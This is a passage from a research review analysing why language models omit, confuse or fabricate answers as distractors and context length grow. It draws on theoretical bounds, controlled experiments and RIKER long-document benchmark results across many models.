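For example, with ρ = 0.5, a₀ = 0 and γ = 3σ, accuracy can be at most 99% with 10 distractors, 87% with 100 and 26% with 1,000. Raising γ to 4σ lifts the ceiling at 1,000 distractors to 97%. In general, γ has to grow at least as fast as σ√(2 ln N). This is slower than the ln N that dilution requires, because the proof leaves out the combined weight of the weaker distractors. Meeting the bound is therefore necessary but may not be enough.

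Ghaffari and colleagues argue that N should be the effective number of distractors, which counts only those with a real chance of scoring close to the target. To test this, they asked Gemma-3-4B-IT, a 4-billion-parameter model, to find a secret code among 20, 50 or 100 other sentences. It was always right when the other sentences were unrelated filler or gave codes with a different label, such as "backup code". When the other sentences copied the target sentence except for the code, accuracy fell to 0% with 20 sentences, 7% with 50 and 0% with 100. In a second version with 50 distractors, accuracy was 67% when one of them was such a copy, 33% when two were and 7% when five were.

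These results are weaker evidence than they look. If the decoys differ from the target only in the number, neither a model nor a careful human reader could tell which code is right. A model guessing among the candidates would be right 50% of the time with one decoy, 33% with two and 17% with five, which is consistent with the observed figures given only 15 trials for each. The condition with labeled codes is more informative. There, up to 100 similar but distinguishable distractors did not reduce accuracy, which supports counting only effective distractors.

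In a better test of resemblance, Ghaffari and colleagues placed one target record among 299 others, keeping the total at about 20,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 100% when the others were unrelated to 89% (four errors in 36 answers) when they used the target's template but named different characters. About a third of Claude's calls in the study failed. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 100% to 97%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. When the other records also shared the target's surname, accuracy was 100% for Claude and 98% for GPT-4.1, so similar names were not the main problem.

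A third test used GPT-4o and decoys that stated other values in natural phrasing. The model answered correctly in 10 of 10 trials with 100 surrounding sentences, and in 8 of 10 at each of 300, 500 and 1,000. Every error was an intrusion, in which the model gave a decoy value from the passage. The bound suggests that accuracy should keep falling, but ten trials per length are too few to show whether it leveled off. The paper's own statistical tests also rejected the assumption of independent scores at N = 100, in both of the models whose attention it examined.

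One remedy that follows from the theory is to filter the text first, which reduces the number of distractors from N to a smaller number K but may discard the answer. Ghaffari and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 questions that each required two passages, along with either the full text or the 16 passages that a keyword search ranked highest. At 512,000 tokens, the search kept both required passages for 79 of 100 questions. On those 79, accuracy was 71% with the filter and 60% without it. Over all 100, the gap shrank to 59% versus 57%, because the search had omitted needed passages for the other 21.

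### Limited memory

In *The Cost of Compression*, Wang, Xu and Guo (2026) offer an account that does not depend on resemblance. They consider a system that must store M independent facts in B bits of memory, where each fact has K equally likely values. Perfect recall takes log₂ K bits per fact, or 3.32 bits when K = 10. With fewer bits per fact, the system must get some facts wrong even though it has seen them all.

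The theorem is about facts a model learns in training, but Wang and colleagues extend it by analogy to facts in a prompt. If a model had 320 bits of working memory for such facts, its error rate could be as low as 1% with 100 facts but no lower than 65% with 1,000. The 320 bits is an assumption, because nobody knows how to measure a real model's working memory in bits. In the theory, the model cannot abstain, so all its errors are wrong values.

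The theory predicts that more memory capacity should move the breaking point to a heavier load. Wang and colleagues taught Qwen3-8B random facts by training a small set of added weights. With more added weights, the model recalled the facts reliably at heavier loads. The experiment varied both load and capacity, but it tested facts stored in weights and did not change the size of the underlying model.

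### What scoring rewards

These accounts don't explain why a model has a particular answering threshold. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) attributes the threshold largely to how developers score models. Most popular tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the chance of being right is p, guessing earns p points on average and declining earns none, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Developers use these scores to choose training methods and models, so they end up favoring models that guess.

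A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points and declining still earns zero. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

Multiplying the expected score by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, or p − t, so answering is worthwhile only when p is greater than t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the rule in each question so that a model can adjust to it.

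Kalai and colleagues illustrate the problem with SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which declined more often and made far fewer errors. The argument also applies when a model can search for documents because, as they note in their earlier preprint, the usual scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing convincing.

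The incentive to guess may be weak outside multiple-choice tests, but distractors may restore it. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that a random guess among four options earns 0.25 points on average, while the advantage of guessing on open-ended questions depends on the model having some real information. A blind guess at a blood pressure reading would earn almost nothing, but a log with four readings gives the model four plausible candidates.

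It is also unclear whether models respond to stated penalties. Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models on SimpleQA and found that they declined more often as the stated threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored worse than they would have by always declining.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters responded much less to the threshold. With the threshold at 0.75, telling the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Under that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by only 0.8 points. Even when Moon told the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so that they only had to compare two numbers, the threshold barely affected their choices.

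This is a problem for penalties stated in prompts, but less so for the claim that scoring shapes models during development. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) added a reward for abstaining to training. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. But no penalty can prevent an error that the model is confident about. A model that mistakes the triage reading for the discharge reading with 95% confidence will answer 148/92 under any of the thresholds above.

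### Where the predictions differ

Entries marked "inferred" in the table below combine a formula with an assumption about how real models behave. The cited papers do not test these entries.

| Account | With more distractors | With a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution | The target's weight falls even if the added text is irrelevant. Unrelated text causes mainly omissions (inferred). | Each extra point of score gap multiplies the tolerable load by 2.7. Larger models benefit only if they have wider gaps (inferred). |
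| False matches | Wrong values increase with the number of lookalikes and hardly at all with irrelevant text. | A lower p helps a lot at light loads and little at very heavy ones (inferred). |
| Fixed answering threshold | Fabrications increase. | If right answers produce stronger evidence, omissions fall and fabrications stay the same (inferred). |
| Threshold raised to limit false alarms | Omissions increase. | Omissions fall at any given rate of false alarms (inferred). |
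| Limited memory | Wrong values increase with the number of independent facts, whether or not they are alike. | Errors begin at a heavier load (inferred for facts in a prompt). |
| Scoring without penalties | Uncertainty caused by load leads to guesses, so wrong values increase more than omissions (inferred). | The model is unsure less often but still guesses when it is (inferred). |

Halving p, the chance that a given distractor is a false match, from 0.001 to 0.0005 cuts the chance of at least one false match from 10% to 5% with 100 distractors, but only from 99% to 92% with 5,000. A larger model with a lower p could therefore do much better than a smaller one on a short document but about as badly on a very long one.

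Two kinds of experiment would separate these accounts. The first replaces irrelevant text with lookalikes of the same length. This should add many errors if false matches are the main problem, and fewer if errors come mostly from the amount of text. The second removes the answer and asks the question again, which shows whether the model's threshold for answering has moved. If adding distractors raises omissions because the model has become more cautious, its fabrication rate should fall or hold steady. If omissions and fabrications both rise, the model has become worse at telling whether the answer is there.

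Signal detection theory gives the most direct reason to expect that increasing model size will reduce omissions more than hallucinations. This prediction holds only if larger models improve mainly by recognizing right answers more strongly and training leaves their thresholds roughly unchanged. Neither condition follows from the theory, and a developer could reverse the pattern without changing the model's size by changing how training rewards abstention.

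## Controlled experiments with competing items

In a controlled experiment, the researcher writes the input and can add items that compete with the answer while holding other things constant. Most of the experiments below use only answerable questions, so they are better evidence about omissions and intrusions than about fabrications.

### Many updates to one item

Wang and Sun built streams of updates in which 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "landform", each receive between 3 and 400 successive values. The updates come in shuffled order, and the model must then give the last value listed for each category, which takes little searching to find.

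Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so a model lost about as many points going from 10 updates to 20 as from 100 to 200. The models, all from May 2025 or earlier, ranged from 0.6 billion to over 600 billion parameters. The medium-sized models started with perfect accuracy, but all except one had fallen to zero by 400 updates. The largest still had fairly high accuracy at that point.

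This decline is more gradual than the simple false-match formula predicts. If every rival had the same independent chance of being mistaken for the answer, accuracy would drop from 90% to 10% as the number of rivals grew 22-fold. A straight-line decline from 3 to 400 updates suggests that some categories are much easier to confuse than others. When Wang and Sun presented the updates in strict sequence instead of shuffling them, accuracy stayed near perfect up to a certain number of updates, then fell abruptly to almost zero. Within a model family, larger models handled more updates before this drop.

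Adding updates also makes the text longer. To separate the two effects, Wang and Sun kept the stream at 46 categories with 125 or 350 updates each and varied how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was right nearly 100% of the time when it had to report two categories, and less than 5% of the time when it had to report all 46. Length alone can't explain that drop, because the stream was equally long in both cases. The number of competing items per category was also the same, but the model had to produce more answers, which increased the total number of competing items across them.

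In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) reassigned a single variable repeatedly, padded the text with unrelated lines, and compared prompts of equal length with and without the reassignments. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect without reassignments and got worse as the number of old values grew. GPT-4o and two models with 70 to 72 billion parameters tolerated more old values but still made errors at 64 old values. All three answered every 320-line prompt correctly when it had no reassignments.

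Newer models do much better on this simple version. With 256 old values, GPT-4o returned an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, even when it could reason briefly first, while GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 correctly. To find errors in stronger models, Guo and colleagues used logs of 2,048 operations that move items among 16 slots, and asked what a given slot held at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 9 of 40 questions and Claude Opus 4.8 on 18, though both answered all 40 correctly when they saw only the final state. These logs are a harder kind of task because the model can't pick the latest line and has to work out the current state step by step. Nine of Opus's 22 failures were responses that hit the output limit, so they are weak evidence of how it handles old values.

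Wang and Sun found that telling a model to forget all earlier updates to a category helped little. Accuracy at 100 updates changed by less than 10 points, and errors clustered on the values just before the instruction. A fake exchange, inserted 120 updates before the end, worked better. It contained a question about the current values, an invented reply and a request to track a new batch. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it had at 30 to 45 without it. The old values were still in the text, so the number of items in a prompt can be a poor measure of how many compete.

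### From recent values to invented ones

Wang and Sun describe three stages in the errors as updates increase. With few updates, a wrong answer is usually the value just before the right one. With more, wrong answers come from much earlier in the stream, and a small but growing share are values that never appeared in it. With the most updates, these invented values become common, although many errors are still among the first few values given for the category. The model also fails more often to return any value for a category.

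In this report's terms, intrusions come first, and omissions and hallucinations both increase later. At least at heavy loads, this looks more like a loss of sensitivity than growing caution. The evidence is indirect, however, because every category has a latest value and the test has no unanswerable questions.

Guo and colleagues found hardly any invented values. Of Qwen2.5-7B's 333 failures in the single-variable test, 331 were old values of the right variable and two were other values from the text. This may be because their test asks for one value at a time. A model that has to write out 46 answers has more opportunities to lose its place, skip a category or fill in a plausible word.

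The studies also differ on which old values intrude. Guo and colleagues found that recent ones were overrepresented. With 64 old values, GPT-4o made seven errors, and each time it gave one of the two most recent old values. This fits Wang and Sun's first stage. But Chattaraj and Raj, whose test closely resembles Wang and Sun's, found that at their lightest load the intruding values came mostly from the start of the stream.

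Outdated information can also cause more errors when it appears closer to the question. Guo and colleagues took dialogues in which a user's preference had changed and moved a mention of the old preference, explicitly marked as out of date, closer to the question without changing any of the messages. The rate at which Qwen2.5-7B answered with the old preference rose from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o never answered with the old preference in either arrangement.

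The answer format can also change the apparent mix of errors. On another test of changing preferences, Qwen2.5-7B was about equally accurate whether it wrote its own answer or chose from a list. Old preferences made up 82.1% of its errors when it wrote freely and 29.4% when it chose from a list. An error mix measured with multiple-choice questions may therefore not apply when a model answers in its own words.

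### First values and latest values

*Transformers Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026), another version of the value-stream study described earlier, reports results for two tasks that use identical streams. The model gives the first value of each of 46 categories in one task and the latest value of each in the other. Psychologists call the difficulty in the first-value task retroactive interference, because later material disrupts memory for earlier material. They call the difficulty in the latest-value task proactive interference.

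All 39 models did better on first values than on latest values. Average accuracy on first values was 93.5% with 3 updates per category, 96.3% with 50, 74.5% with 100 and 27.4% with 300. On latest values, it fell from 85% with 3 updates to 2% with 300. In contrast, people in comparable memory experiments usually lose old associations more easily than new ones.

To compare models, Chattaraj and Raj reduce each model's results to one score per task, the area under its accuracy curve with the number of updates on a logarithmic scale:

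score = 100 × ∫ A(N) d(log₁₀(N + 1)), from N = 3 to N = 300

A(N) is the proportion of answers that are correct with N updates. A model that is always right scores about 188. Scores on the two tasks were almost unrelated, with one explaining only 4% of the variance in the other.

The listed parameter counts explained 49% of the variance in first-value scores but only 6% in latest-value scores, and the latter was not statistically significant. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that a larger model has room to store many values without overlap, which protects the first value, but that choosing the latest value depends on attention, which extra parameters don't improve. They call this explanation unconfirmed because they did not look inside the models.

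### How far to trust the size result

Wang and Sun reached a different conclusion about latest values. Across 30 open models, size class significantly predicted how well a model held up. Size and context length together explained 26% of the variance, and size accounted for nearly all of that, because context length had no significant effect. They left out reasoning models, most of whose tests did not finish, and closed models whose sizes were uncertain.

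Many of the model sizes in Chattaraj and Raj's regression are guesses. They list GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano at 2.5 trillion parameters each, and GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano at 1.76 trillion each, though the names suggest that the nano models are far smaller than the full ones. Only 13 of the 39 models have published sizes. Running the regression on just those 13, with size on a logarithmic scale, changes the result considerably.

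| Models included | Variance in first-value scores explained by size | Variance in latest-value scores explained by size |
|---|---|---|
| All 39, with sizes as listed | 49% | 6% |
| The 13 with published sizes | 47% | 35% |
| The 11 of those with at least 8 billion parameters | 27% | 1% |

The bottom two rows are new calculations from the study's scores. When models with guessed sizes are excluded, size predicts latest-value scores fairly well, but nearly all of the relationship comes from two very small Llama models that could hardly do the task. The relationship disappears among models above 8 billion parameters. Eleven models are too few to settle the matter, but a size effect limited to small models would reconcile the two studies, because several of the open models Wang and Sun tested had fewer than 8 billion parameters.

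A model's developer seems to matter more than its size for latest values. The seven Claude models took the top seven places. Claude 4.5 Haiku, which Chattaraj and Raj guess has 15 billion parameters, scored 128.5, while GPT-5 scored 99.2.

Some of the lowest latest-value scores may have causes other than interference. OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini each scored 22.0, the score the formula gives a model that is always right with 3 updates and never right with 10 or more. Such a sudden drop in a strong reasoning model could mean that it ran out of output space or failed to complete its list. o1-preview, an early release of o1, had the same first-value score as o1 but scored 76.0 on latest values. With 200 or more updates, individual sessions on latest values tended to score either above 85% or below 5%, so an average near the middle can come from a mix of very high and very low scores.

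Other entries are hard to explain. GPT-5's first-value score of 186.4 is higher than the formula allows, since an accuracy of 38% with 300 updates limits the score to about 182. Llama-3.2-3B scores lower on first values than the 1-billion-parameter model from the same family (113.6 against 126.1). Five models from three companies have the same first-value score, 162.5. The finding that first values are easier still stands, since it held for every model, but these entries are a reason not to read much into the precise percentages for size.

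### Omissions in both tasks

Chattaraj and Raj also sorted 5,409 first-value errors and 9,753 latest-value errors by type.

| Error type | First-value task | Latest-value task |
|---|---|---|
| No value returned | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Another value from the same category | 46.0% | 56.1% |
| A value from a different category | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| A value never shown | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| A partial match | 1.8% | 0.7% |

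They interpret these figures as two kinds of failure. In the first-value task, the model can't retrieve any value (an omission), while in the latest-value task, it returns an older value instead (an intrusion). Combined with the size result, this might seem to mean that larger models eliminate omissions but not intrusions.

The table doesn't support that conclusion. Missing values and intrusions each make up a large share of the errors in both tasks. The latest-value task also produced more errors overall, which the shares don't show. It had about 4,100 missing values and 5,500 same-category intrusions, compared with about 2,700 and 2,500 in the first-value task. If the models answered similar numbers of questions in each task, asking for the latest value produced more errors of both types.

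The regressions also use accuracy, which counts a missing value and a wrong value as equally bad. They show that size helps on one task and may help less on another. Finding out whether size reduces omissions more than intrusions would require breaking down the error table by model size.

In the latest-value task, only 8.6% of the cases with no value included an explicit refusal, such as a statement that the text did not settle the question. In the first-value task, none did. The other omissions were unmarked, so a user who asked for 46 values and got 41 would have to notice the gap. These omissions are poor evidence of caution, because caution would be expected to produce more explicit refusals.

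The near absence of inventions is harder to reconcile with Wang and Sun's last stage. Averaging over all loads is unlikely to explain it. Accuracy on latest values was only 2% with 300 updates, so heavy loads must have produced a large part of the errors, and if invented values had been common there, they would have made up more than 0.2% of the total. Different definitions may explain a little, because Wang and Sun count values outside the "update history", which might include values from other categories, but Chattaraj and Raj found few of those either.

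A more likely cause of the disagreement is that the studies kept different responses. Chattaraj and Raj dropped sessions in which they could extract answers for fewer than half the categories. Those are probably the sessions where the model's output broke down most and where invented and missing values were most common. Wang and Sun also went up to 400 updates and tested models as small as 0.6 billion parameters. They chart the share of each error without giving percentages, so the size of the disagreement is uncertain. It is still fair to conclude that, under this kind of load, models mostly confuse or drop values that were in the text, and that invented values become a serious problem only when the output is close to breaking down, if at all.

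### A few lookalikes among many passages

In the streams, every competing item has the same form as the answer. Search engines retrieve a more varied mix of passages, some on the topic of the question and others irrelevant. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) tested how the proportion of hard distractors matters. They gave models a question, one passage with the answer, and enough other passages to fill a fixed length of up to 128,000 tokens. Hard distractors were passages that ranked highly in a keyword search for the question but did not contain the answer. The rest was either random Wikipedia text or a few repeated filler sentences about grass and sky.

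The table gives accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, at 128,000 tokens with filler as the easy text. The last column is the share of the total drop in accuracy that occurred between 0% and 10% hard distractors. If each hard distractor lowered accuracy by the same amount, this share would be 10%.

| Model | 0% hard | 1% hard | 10% hard | 100% hard | Share of loss in the first tenth |
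|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.5% | 35.0% | 29.0% | 23.0% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 69.0% | 45.5% | 32.5% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0% | 85.5% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 58% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.5% | 88.0% | 84.5% | 77.5% | 50% |

Each figure comes from 200 questions, so differences of a few points may be chance. The paper's text attributes the 58% to Qwen2.5-7B, but its accuracy figures match Llama-3.1-8B. The overall pattern is clear in all four models and fits the dilution formula, in which one close rival takes as much attention as many distant ones.

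A small share of hard distractors can still be many passages. The passages were about 100 to 150 tokens long, so a full prompt held around a thousand of them, of which 10% is roughly a hundred and 1% is about ten. The number of hard distractors seems to matter as well as the proportion. Replacing all the filler with hard distractors lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 6.5 points at 4,000 tokens and by 25 points at 128,000.

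Qwen3-Next-80B, the largest model, lost 14 points between no hard distractors and all hard distractors, while the others lost 25 to 35.5. This is some evidence that size helps models handle hard distractors, but Qwen3-Next-80B is also from a newer generation than the two 7- and 8-billion-parameter models and has a different design.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether removing distractors restores accuracy. They cut a text of about 131,000 tokens in two ways, removing mostly hard distractors in the first condition and mostly random passages in the second. Accuracy improved by nearly the same amount in both conditions down to 47,000 tokens, so most of the benefit came from shortening the text. The results diverged only at 27,000 tokens, when hard distractors made up 3% of the remaining distracting text in the first condition and 97% in the second. Removing half the hard distractors may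 therefore help little more than removing any other text.

At a fixed length, adding lookalikes clearly increased errors, and the first few caused most of the increase. Once the text contained many lookalikes, length mattered more. Researchers testing whether resemblance or length causes the errors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about how much resemblance matters, depending on how many lookalikes were in the text at the start.

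The experiment measured only accuracy, so the steep early fall could consist of omissions, intrusions or both.

### A passage that supports the wrong answer

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, separated answering from abstaining. He asked three models (3.8 to 8 billion parameters) the same questions with different sets of five passages. In the missing condition, all five were hard distractors that didn't contain the answer. In the misleading condition, one of the five was the original source passage with the right answer replaced by a wrong one. One altered passage, for example, gave Anne Archer as the singer of a song instead of Tami Lynn.

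When told to abstain if the context lacked enough information, the models answered at most 1% of questions in the missing condition. In the misleading condition, they answered 41.6% on average, ranging from 13.6% to 74.3% across models and question sets. They almost never answered when the hard distractors were only on topic, but often did when a single passage fitted the question.

Setiawan then classified all 2,350 answers to misleading questions, pooled across five methods of getting the models to abstain. Of these answers, 59.6% were the planted name or value, 36.2% were some other wrong answer, and 4.3% were the true answer. With the explicit instruction alone, 63% were the planted name or value.

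Setiawan counts every answer in the misleading condition as a failure. This is a strict standard, because the models were told to use only the provided context and the altered passage contained an answer. A model that replied "Anne Archer" was factually wrong, but it followed the text, so its answer is not a hallucination by the definition used here. Nothing in the five passages would have revealed the change. The 36.2% is more troubling because those answers were neither planted nor true. They might have come from the other four passages or from the models' memory, and the study does not distinguish between these sources.

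The instruction to abstain also reduced the share of questions answered when all five passages supported the right answer, from 91.7% to 79.3%. Of the 378 answers that became abstentions, 54.2% had been wrong and 45.8% right. In return, the share of misleading questions answered fell from 58.2% to 41.6%. This trade-off is expected from a higher answering threshold.

A stricter method pushed the trade-off further by also asking the model each question without any passages. It abstained if this answer conflicted with the one based on the passages and the model was reasonably confident in its answer from memory. This reduced the share of misleading questions answered to 13.3%, but the model answered only 33.4% of the questions for which it had good passages. Asking the model to reason about whether the passages were sufficient helped little, because an altered passage contains enough information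 to answer.

Distractors did not make the models much more cautious in this test. Under the explicit instruction, the models answered 79.3% of questions when given five good passages and 79.0% when hard distractors replaced two of them. The prompts held only five passages, however, and the results might differ with a thousand.

### Which models abstain and which answer

Models can also respond differently to the same distractors. In July 2025, Chroma put a sentence about the best writing advice from a college classmate into long texts, along with four near-copies. One attributed the advice to a professor, and another described advice that the writer no longer valued. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to abstain when uncertain and to respond that the text had no answer. GPT models had the highest rates of what Chroma calls hallucination, and often gave confident wrong answers.

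The right sentence was always present, so the Claude models' abstentions were omissions. Many of the GPT models' "hallucinations" were probably intrusions, because two of the four near-copies often appeared in wrong answers. The same load therefore led to different errors in different models, as signal detection theory predicts when models have different answering thresholds.

Chroma saw similar behavior with chat histories of about 113,000 tokens. When asked how many days passed between attending a gardening workshop and planting tomato saplings, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give the dates, although it did. Both Claude 4 models did worse on the full histories than older Claude models, largely because they abstained more. The older models probably guessed more often, so a test with unanswerable questions might have reversed that ranking.

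All 18 models in Chroma's report are now well over a year old, and the contrast between the two companies may not have lasted. In the closed-book test in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, one version of ChatGPT abstained most and another abstained least, with the Claude models in between.

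## Tests on long documents

RIKER, a test that Roig developed at Kamiwaza AI, includes unanswerable questions, unlike most of the controlled experiments. It is the most detailed source on how omissions and hallucinations change with text length and model size, though it doesn't isolate omissions.

### How RIKER works

RIKER begins with a database of invented people, companies and contracts. A program then uses templates to turn these records into leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations. As Roig explains in an earlier paper, *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), all the documents draw on one pool of names, so the agent who closed a lease can also appear in a field report and an evaluation. The database supplies the answer to every question, so scoring doesn't require a human or a second model.

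The questions come in twelve types. Four ask for a fact from a single document, such as the monthly rent in a particular lease. Six require the model to combine information from several documents, for example by counting one landlord's leases. The last two are unanswerable. One asks about people or companies that don't appear in any of the documents, and the other asks about an optional clause that a particular lease lacks, such as an early termination fee. The right reply to both is "Unknown" or "N/A".

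In March 2026, Roig published results for 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. All 35 were tested on about 32,000 tokens of documents, 26 also on 128,000, and 11 on 200,000. Each model ran eight times at each of four temperatures, a setting that controls how random its output is. Roig's main tables show each model at the temperature and on the hardware that gave it the highest overall accuracy, so they make the models look somewhat better than they usually are.

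Lewis (2026), in *Benchmarking Information Retrieval and LLM Hallucination with RIKER*, extended the test to 91 models, including GPT-5.4, and averaged over runs instead of picking the best one. Lewis works for the analyst firm Signal65, which produced the report in partnership with Kamiwaza, so it isn't an independent check on Roig's results. But the report lists single-document accuracy and accuracy on unanswerable questions at every length, so readers can follow both errors together.

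RIKER measures grounding error on the single-document questions, and this metric counts omissions and wrong values together. It may also include a few fabrications, because some of these questions ask about optional clauses and have "N/A" as the right answer. The fabrication rate doesn't distinguish a fee copied from another lease from one that appears in none of the documents.

### Both errors as the text grows

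In Roig's results, Qwen3 Coder 480B's grounding error rose from 7% at 32,000 tokens to 18% at 200,000, and its fabrication rate rose from 12% to 28%. GLM 4.6's fabrication rate rose from 7% to about 70%. The table below gives both rates at all three lengths, calculated from Lewis's accuracy figures. Some entries differ from Roig's by a few points because Lewis averaged over runs.

| Model | Grounding error, 32K | 128K | 200K | Fabrication, 32K | 128K | 200K |
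|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, reasoning on | 0.9% | 4.4% | 4.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 2.9% | 6.5% | 7.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning on | 0.3% | 2.1% | 2.8% | 28.4% | 27.4% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.3% | 9.1% | 8.3% | 6.4% | 8.3% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 7.6% | 17.5% | 18.3% | 14.2% | 20.5% | 27.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.3% | 19.3% | 24.0% | 30.9% | 39.7% | 44.3% |
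| Qwen3-4B (2507 release) | 11.0% | 26.4% | 42.1% | 26.9% | 31.1% | 31.4% |
| GLM 4.6 | 5.7% | 10.2% | 47.0% | 8.3% | 15.2% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.0% | 50.4% | – | 40.0% | 38.1% | – |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | 33.4% | 51.5% | – | 43.4% | 35.3% | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 84.9% | 86.5% | – | 47.4% | 30.8% | – |

Lewis tested 54 configurations at both 32,000 and 200,000 tokens. A configuration is a model with particular settings, so one model can appear several times. Grounding error was higher at the longer length in all 54, by a median of about 8 points. Fabrication rose less consistently, by a median of about 5 points, and it fell or stayed level in eight configurations.

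For GPT-5.4, one of the eight, grounding error more than doubled while the fabrication rate fell by about a point. This could happen if the model found weaker evidence in a longer text and replied "Unknown" more often, but Lewis's tables don't show how many of the failures were "Unknown". Roig's paper promises to release the raw outputs, and counting the "Unknown" replies to answerable questions in them could separate omissions from wrong values for the open models.

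The last three rows show weak models that fabricated less as the text grew, but their reading did not improve. Llama 3.1 8B and Granite 4.0 H Small failed on about a third of single-document questions at 32,000 tokens and half at 128,000. Llama 3.2 1B failed on about 85% at both lengths. A model that said "Unknown" more often would produce the same pattern. Picking the best temperature can also exaggerate the drop in fabrication. Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell by 8 points in Roig's table but only 2 in Lewis's averages.

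GLM 4.6 is the opposite case, because it could no longer read the documents reliably but kept answering. At 200,000 tokens, it answered about half of the single-document questions correctly and gave specific answers to most of the unanswerable ones. Endless repetition, a common failure on long inputs, explains little of this, because Roig found that at most about 5% of the model's responses at that length reached the output limit. In Roig's earlier paper, raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 nearly eliminated such repetition, but overall accuracy fell from 37% to 27%.

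### Why the two reports disagree about length

Roig calls context length the strongest driver of increased fabrication, whereas Lewis concludes that length affects fabrication less than it affects retrieval. Their data differ less than their conclusions do. In Roig's tables, each model's lowest fabrication rate rose by a median of about 4 points from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens across 26 models, and it fell for seven of them. Most of the steep rises came at 200,000 tokens, where Roig had data for only 11 models and the median rise from 32,000 was about 10 points. Lewis's larger set includes newer models, such as the bigger Qwen3.5 ones, whose fabrication rates barely changed.

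Longer RIKER texts also contain more distractors. In Roig's earlier paper, the three lengths contained 110, 369 and 637 documents, and the number of leases rose from 10 to 60. A question about one lease therefore had 9 other leases as distractors in the shortest text and 59 in the longest. The numbers of tokens, documents and distractors all grew about sixfold, so we can't tell from RIKER which of them caused the extra errors. The questions also differ between lengths.

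The earlier paper also shows how misleading a small set of unanswerable questions can be. Its 32,000-token test had 110 questions, only about a tenth of them unanswerable. Qwen3-Next-80B's fabrication rate appeared to drop from 40.9% at that length to 9.6% at 128,000 tokens. Roig suspected that the small sample explained the drop. In the March study, which used many more questions, the same model's rate went from 7.0% to 8.0%.

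A model's measured fabrication rate can vary, even in large tests. At 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated answers to 20.4% of unanswerable questions in the earlier paper and 7.7% in the March study. At 32,000 tokens in the March study, its rate was 6.4% on one company's chips and 14.4% on another's, which Roig attributes to different versions of the software running the model. No other model showed a similar gap between platforms. Comparing models within a study is therefore safer than comparing results across studies.

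As length increased, accuracy fell most on questions that combine documents. In Roig's results, Qwen3 Coder 480B's accuracy on these questions fell from 93% to 61%. One type asks for a complete list, such as everyone who rents from a given landlord. It would be a natural test for omissions, but both reports combine its results with those for counting, adding and comparing in a single score.

### Both errors by model size

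The suggestion that larger models mainly fix one of the two errors dates to at least 2024. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) divided questions by whether the supplied text held enough information for a definite answer, then sorted each response as correct, abstaining or hallucinating. The larger models of the time, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did well when the text was sufficient but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it wasn't. Smaller models such as Gemma 2 often hallucinated or abstained even when the text was sufficient.

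The models also answered more questions when they were given text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without text and 52% with search results. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of the additional answers were right, because the text often helped even when it was incomplete.

Joren and colleagues used short inputs of at most 6,000 tokens and a language model to label each text as sufficient or insufficient. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. The two groups contained different questions, so the insufficient group may have been harder in other ways. A wrong answer counted as a hallucination even if it came from the text, so the category includes intrusions.

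RIKER allows a closer comparison because it covers several model families that come in more than one size. The figures below are from Roig's test at 32,000 tokens.

| Family | Parameters | Grounding error | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 14B | 17.1% | 25.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32B | 11.7% | 22.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72B | 5.6% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3 | 4B | 19.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3 | 8B | 18.3% | 27.5% |
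| Qwen3 | 14B | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3 | 32B | 9.1% | 21.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 33.0% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70B | 10.1% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 405B | 4.9% | 26.5% |

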